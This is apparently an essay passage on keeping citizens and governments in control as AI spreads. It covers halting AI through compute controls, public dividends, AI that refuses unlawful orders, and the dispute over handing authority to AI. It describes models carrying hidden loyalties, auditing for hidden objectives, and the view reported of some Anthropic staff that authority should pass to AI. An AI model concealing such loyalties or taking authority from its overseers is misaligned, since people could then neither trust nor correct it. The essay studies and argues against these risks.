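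The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A company could then ask a court whether officials had followed the act, and Congress could amend it. But a statute can still leave too much to one person. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Whether that amounted to control by law would depend on what the secretary had to prove and to whom.

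None of these proposals is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the others have none. While Congress was still debating audits, a White House body called the SI Force told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Europe's delay

The European Union has the most extensive AI law of any democracy, but has postponed much of it. Strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July delayed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

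In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. The European Commission said there would be no pause, then proposed one four months later. The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. The American government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. For most high-risk systems, the companies got 16 of the 24 months they had requested.

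The delay helped businesses that sell or use high-risk systems more than it helped the developers of general-purpose models, whose own duties had begun in August 2025. The European Parliament and national governments had to approve the delay in public, and they used the same amendment to ban apps that make fake nude images. Control by law can therefore be looser than control by discretion, but Europeans who wanted the original dates knew what had changed and who was responsible.

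### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

All these cases assume that a government which decides to restrain AI can do so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that this may not remain true. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The paper examines whether major governments could still halt AI development if they later decided that AI had become too dangerous, rather than calling for an immediate halt.

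Barnett's plan for a halt relies on controlling computing power. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research that would allow smaller runs to produce more powerful models. Countries would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett wants to control training because it may take 100,000 chips, whereas a few are enough to run the finished model.

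The plan could fail in four ways. Chips could spread until nobody could find them all. Better methods could produce dangerous models with less computing power, or with many small clusters working together. Someone could train a dangerous model before the ban, and other countries could never be sure that every copy had been deleted. Finally, politics could prevent action because people had come to depend on AI, companies lobbied against restraint, or rival countries refused inspections.

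Barnett lists 15 pathways to failure and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Company influence is among the four he rates reversible. The fight over preempting state AI laws supports that rating, since the House passed a ten-year moratorium on those laws in 2025 but the industry had lost the argument by late 2026. But company influence can still cause irreversible harm if it delays a law until after someone has released a dangerous model.

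The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to keep this ability. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, yet they lost it within hours of the letter. This was possible because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic could control. Barnett notes that the files of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. If Anthropic had published Fable's files, the same letter from the commerce secretary would not have removed the copies people had downloaded.

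The episode was also a much easier test than the one Barnett has in mind. The government stopped people from using two models but didn't stop Anthropic from keeping them or training new ones. Customers could switch to the company's other models, so 18 days without Fable is weak evidence of how voters would react to losing AI they relied on. The letter had no effect on Chinese developers, and a lasting halt would need China's agreement.

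Delay is a bigger problem for the laws than for the letter. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or about 5 to 460 over 18 months. A model that needs 100,000 chips when Congress passes the act might need anywhere from about 19,000 when the rules begin, which inspectors could easily find, to about 200, which they might miss.

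That range is too wide to show how soon the window will close, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor data centres, requiring developers to report on their models, and talking to China. SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections already cover a small part of this, though a ten-year moratorium on state laws would have prevented them.

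Barnett is concerned more with whether governments could restrain AI than with whether citizens could restrain governments. His plan would require officials to know where nearly every advanced chip is and what it is being used for, and might require them to interview researchers regularly about their work. A president with those powers could stop a reckless company much more reliably than Trump's commerce secretary could in June, but he could also stop a company that had refused to help him spy on his opponents.

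## What could keep citizens in control?

Citizens need safeguards that restrain presidents as well as AI companies. Some proposals would replace the economic leverage that people lose to AI. Others would stop leaders from misusing AI, reduce companies' influence, or help legislatures and courts keep up.

### Alaska's dividend

If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, a government could respond by making everyone a shareholder. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays every eligible resident an equal dividend each year. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation put the fund at $91.9bn in June 2026, or about $150,000 per recipient. That autumn, nearly 600,000 people were due $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

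The money doesn't seem to make people stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though more Alaskans worked part-time.

The dividend's political history is less encouraging. For more than thirty years, a formula in state law set the amount. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including vetoes (Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). Walker said the cut was needed to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

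Alaska's legislators now decide the amount of the Permanent Fund dividend each year. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Keithley, a critic of the cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026, more than three times what people got.

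This happened even though Alaskans like the dividend. In 1999 more than 80% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, and Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising full payments. But the fund now provides most of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), and Alaska has no state income tax. Full dividends would have required new taxes or cuts to services, and elected legislators usually chose smaller dividends.

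### Does a payment give people power?

A payment that a government can cancel gives people much less leverage than a job does. Workers can stop working, but recipients can't put pressure on a government by refusing its money. They can vote, and they can spend the money on a lawyer, a campaign or a bus to a protest, but that spending depends on the government continuing to pay.

An equal payment to everyone is therefore much safer than one that depends on the judgement of an official or an AI system. Walker could halve everyone's dividend but couldn't stop a particular critic's cheque. Cutting everyone's payment angers hundreds of thousands of voters at once, but a government that decided each payment separately could quietly punish protesters one by one.

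Constitutional protection also helps. Alaska's constitution bars legislators from spending the fund's principal, and they can't change this without a public vote. The dividend formula is only in an ordinary law. The principal has survived every budget crisis, while the dividend has fallen to less than a third of the amount due under that formula. But constitutional protection would fail against a leader who ignored the courts.

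Giving people their own shares would make payments harder to cancel, but people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of insiders ended up owning much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, though it would also stop people from selling their shares for cash in an emergency.

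### Public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national version of Alaska's fund. Under his bill, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would make direct payments to the public and could pay for housing. Congress would have to pass the bill, and shareholders could challenge it in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

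The payments would be small at first. If the companies were worth $4tn, the fund's stake would be worth $2tn, and paying out 5% a year would give 340 million Americans about $300 each. Paying everyone $20,000 a year would require a fund of $136tn, so the companies would have to become almost 70 times as valuable.

The fund would have a lot of political power from the start. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get voting rights and seats on company boards. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes at every large AI developer. The companies would then be much less able to check one another or the president.

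In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government both control over these companies and a reason never to let them fail. Voters would have a similar conflict of interest, since a fine or a delayed model could shrink their payments from the public stake. President Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such stakes as protection against regulation.

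Congress could reduce these dangers by giving the fund non-voting shares, or by dividing the shares among several independent funds. Norway's oil fund, for comparison, may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in almost any company. Non-voting shares would protect people's incomes but give them no say over what the companies built.

### Keeping workers needed

Bell and Korinek would rather preserve workers' leverage than replace it. They want governments to fund research into AI that helps people do their jobs, support unions, give workers a say over new technology, and stop taxing employment more heavily than automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes took at least 25% of labour income but only about 5% of the income from equipment and software.

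Workers can also negotiate limits on AI while employers still need them. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from making them use AI. The contract lasted three years, so the writers needed enough leverage to win the same terms again.

These measures would probably work best while AI is good at some parts of a job and bad at others. If AI could do the whole job for a tenth of the cost, equal taxes wouldn't save the job. A large subsidy might, but a worker whose employer keeps her only for the subsidy has little to gain from a strike. Governments would also worry about losing business to countries that automated faster. Steering AI can therefore allow time for other reforms, but it can't protect people's leverage indefinitely.

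### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Citizens also rely on soldiers and officials to disobey a leader who tries to seize power. Forethought proposes that AI systems replacing them should refuse too. Developers would train models to follow the law and not to help with coups, and government contracts would require this. No single person would command enough military AI to take over a country. Orders would pass through several officers, and judges might be able to veto some orders.

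Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A leader would then still need the cooperation of human soldiers to put down an uprising.

A rule against helping with coups is hard to write because many of the steps toward one are legal. Planning a takeover can look like ordinary lobbying, and someone searching for flaws in military software may want to fix them. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records of how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

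A model could also pass every test while secretly serving one person. Auditors would look for such a loyalty in the model's internal workings, training data and training code. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This is encouraging, but a real plotter might hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid their objective.

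Developers can make it harder to build hidden loyalties into a model by having different teams control different stages of training and several people review all the code. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model's files.

Governments could protect themselves by buying military AI from several companies. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of selling a model with a hidden loyalty, and that any important action needs two of the three models to agree. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two models are compromised is about 0.7%. But the risks wouldn't be independent if all three suppliers had used the same company's AI to build their models.

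Competition among AI suppliers protects a government from a disloyal one, but it may also let a president choose the most obedient. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had a contract with OpenAI almost immediately. Rules against unlawful use would therefore have to bind every supplier.

Forethought also wants to stop a small group from being the only people with access to the strongest AI. It recommends different arrangements for different abilities:

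| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Planning and strategy | The public if possible; otherwise auditors, company staff and all political parties |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Developers' employees and auditors |
| Weapons research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

When the government examines a model before release, Congress could require that opposition leaders get access to its planning abilities at the same time as the White House. Sharing its hacking abilities would be riskier, since every extra user could leak or misuse the model.

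A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that the leader couldn't change some of them alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems right for a leader who hasn't yet planned to seize power, but it is less reassuring when a president has already dismissed the officials who are supposed to object.

### Who would write the rules?

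AI developers currently write most of the rules that their models follow, in documents often called model specs. Citizens don't vote on these documents, and a company can change its spec at any time. But if the White House wrote the rules instead, presidents would decide which of their own orders an AI system could refuse.

A legislature could set a few minimum rules, such as a ban on hidden loyalties and on using government AI to benefit a political party. Developers would write and publish the details, and courts would settle disputes. A later U.S. Congress could repeal the minimum rules, but it would have to do so in public, so citizens would have a clear warning if it voted to let the army's AI break the law.

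Even good rules requiring AI to follow the law would not stop a government from weakening democracy by lawful means. An AI system that always followed the law would have helped Viktor Orbán's government force out Hungary's senior judges, because parliament had lawfully changed their retirement age. A human official might have resigned or delayed. Developers could train AI to refuse lawful orders that weaken democracy, but that would give their products a veto over elected governments. It is probably better to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as running elections and commanding troops inside the country, even if AI would be cheaper.

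### Money and expertise

American legislators have limited power to restrict AI companies' spending on elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress limit donations to candidates, which can work like bribes, but not what people spend independently of campaigns. *Citizens United* (2010) gave companies the same freedom to spend, and a lower court then removed the limits on donations to super PACs. A constitutional amendment could reverse this, but it would need the support of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 states.

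The Supreme Court might also change its mind, or decide that the lower court went too far. In 2024 Maine's voters limited donations to super PACs to $5,000, partly to create a test case. A federal judge blocked the limit the next year.

Disclosure is on firmer legal ground, since eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld it. The DISCLOSE Act, which Senate Republicans have blocked several times, would require nonprofits that spend on elections to name donors who give $10,000 or more. Arizona's voters passed a stricter state law in 2022 that requires disclosure of the money's original source, even if it passed through several groups. Reporters and rival candidates read such records, though few voters do. Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from openly threatening to spend millions against a legislator.

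Bell and Korinek also recommend public money for campaigns. In 2017, Seattle began sending residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen found that the programme more than quadrupled the number of donors. Vouchers give politicians a reason to seek support from people with no money to donate, which would matter more if AI left more people without wages. But they don't limit outside spending. Amazon put about $1.5m into Seattle's 2019 council elections, although most of the candidates it supported lost.

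Legislators could also depend less on companies for technical advice. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it to save about $22m a year. Even adjusted for inflation, that annual cost is less than the $79m that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms. A new office could test companies' claims for members of both parties. It would struggle to match AI developers' salaries, and its staff might hope to work for those companies later. Congress could also close it again, which would be less likely if both parties found it useful.

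### Helping institutions keep up

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could help citizens and institutions keep up with faster decisions. A resident could ask an agent to check every planning application in her town and tell her when one affected her street. A legislator could have an agent compare a 900-page bill with existing law overnight, and a court could use one to find contradictions in a government's evidence.

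AI may also help people reach agreement. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Google DeepMind researchers had a model draft statements that summed up a group's views on a political question. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups discussed questions set by researchers, so the result doesn't show that the model would help when companies or parties have a lot to lose.

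But agents could overwhelm the institutions they are supposed to help. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies and 7.7 million from one college student on the other side of the debate. Better AI could make such comments look original. Letters to legislators also matter partly because the effort of writing one shows that the writer cares. If an agent can write a thousand in a minute, legislators will have good reason to ignore them all.

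Courts could have the same problem. If AI made it easy to appeal every refused disability payment, more people would get the money they were owed, but the appeals office might have ten times as many cases. Officials would then be tempted to let AI decide cases. Governments would have to hire more judges to keep those decisions in human hands.

Citizens would also need AI agents that served their interests. An agent that summarised the news or recommended a candidate could favour the company that made it, and users might never notice. Legislators could give providers a legal duty of loyalty to users, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Parliaments and courts could check important advice using models from more than one company. These measures would not make up for the loss of a free press or independent courts.

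Legislatures can sometimes slow the executive down instead of becoming faster themselves. For example, emergency orders could expire after two weeks unless legislators voted to extend them. Under that rule, the 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models would have needed a vote in Congress to last that long. Leaders may try to avoid such limits by reissuing the same order. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, declared a series of 60-day emergencies during the COVID-19 pandemic, until the state's supreme court stopped him in 2021.

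### Should people let AI govern?

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is clearly better at preventing disasters or curing disease, more people could die if humans keep control.

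The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

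Rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

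Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

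The executives' stated positions are therefore closer than the argument suggests. All three companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and all three leaders say that people should govern. Dean Ball, who leads long-term strategy work at OpenAI, thinks the danger is resignation to AI control. He told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry expect AI to take control because they consider it inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

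Amodei's distinction is useful, but many government decisions fall on both sides of it. Assessing a disability claim, for example, is both a task and an exercise of state power. Computers already help make some life-and-death decisions of this kind. In the United States, software ranks patients for each donated kidney, using a formula that people wrote. For years, a common blood test overestimated many Black patients' kidney function, which delayed their placement on the waiting list. The transplant network banned that version of the test and in 2023 began crediting those patients for the time they had lost.

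People stayed in control of kidney allocation because they could find the mistake, argue about it in public and change the formula. An AI system that worked out its own way of ranking patients might save more lives, but its mistakes would be harder to find. Taking a decision back from AI can also become too disruptive. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and Anthropic could return that work to its engineers only by slowing down a great deal. Before handing over a decision, a government could check whether its staff could still make it for a month without AI.
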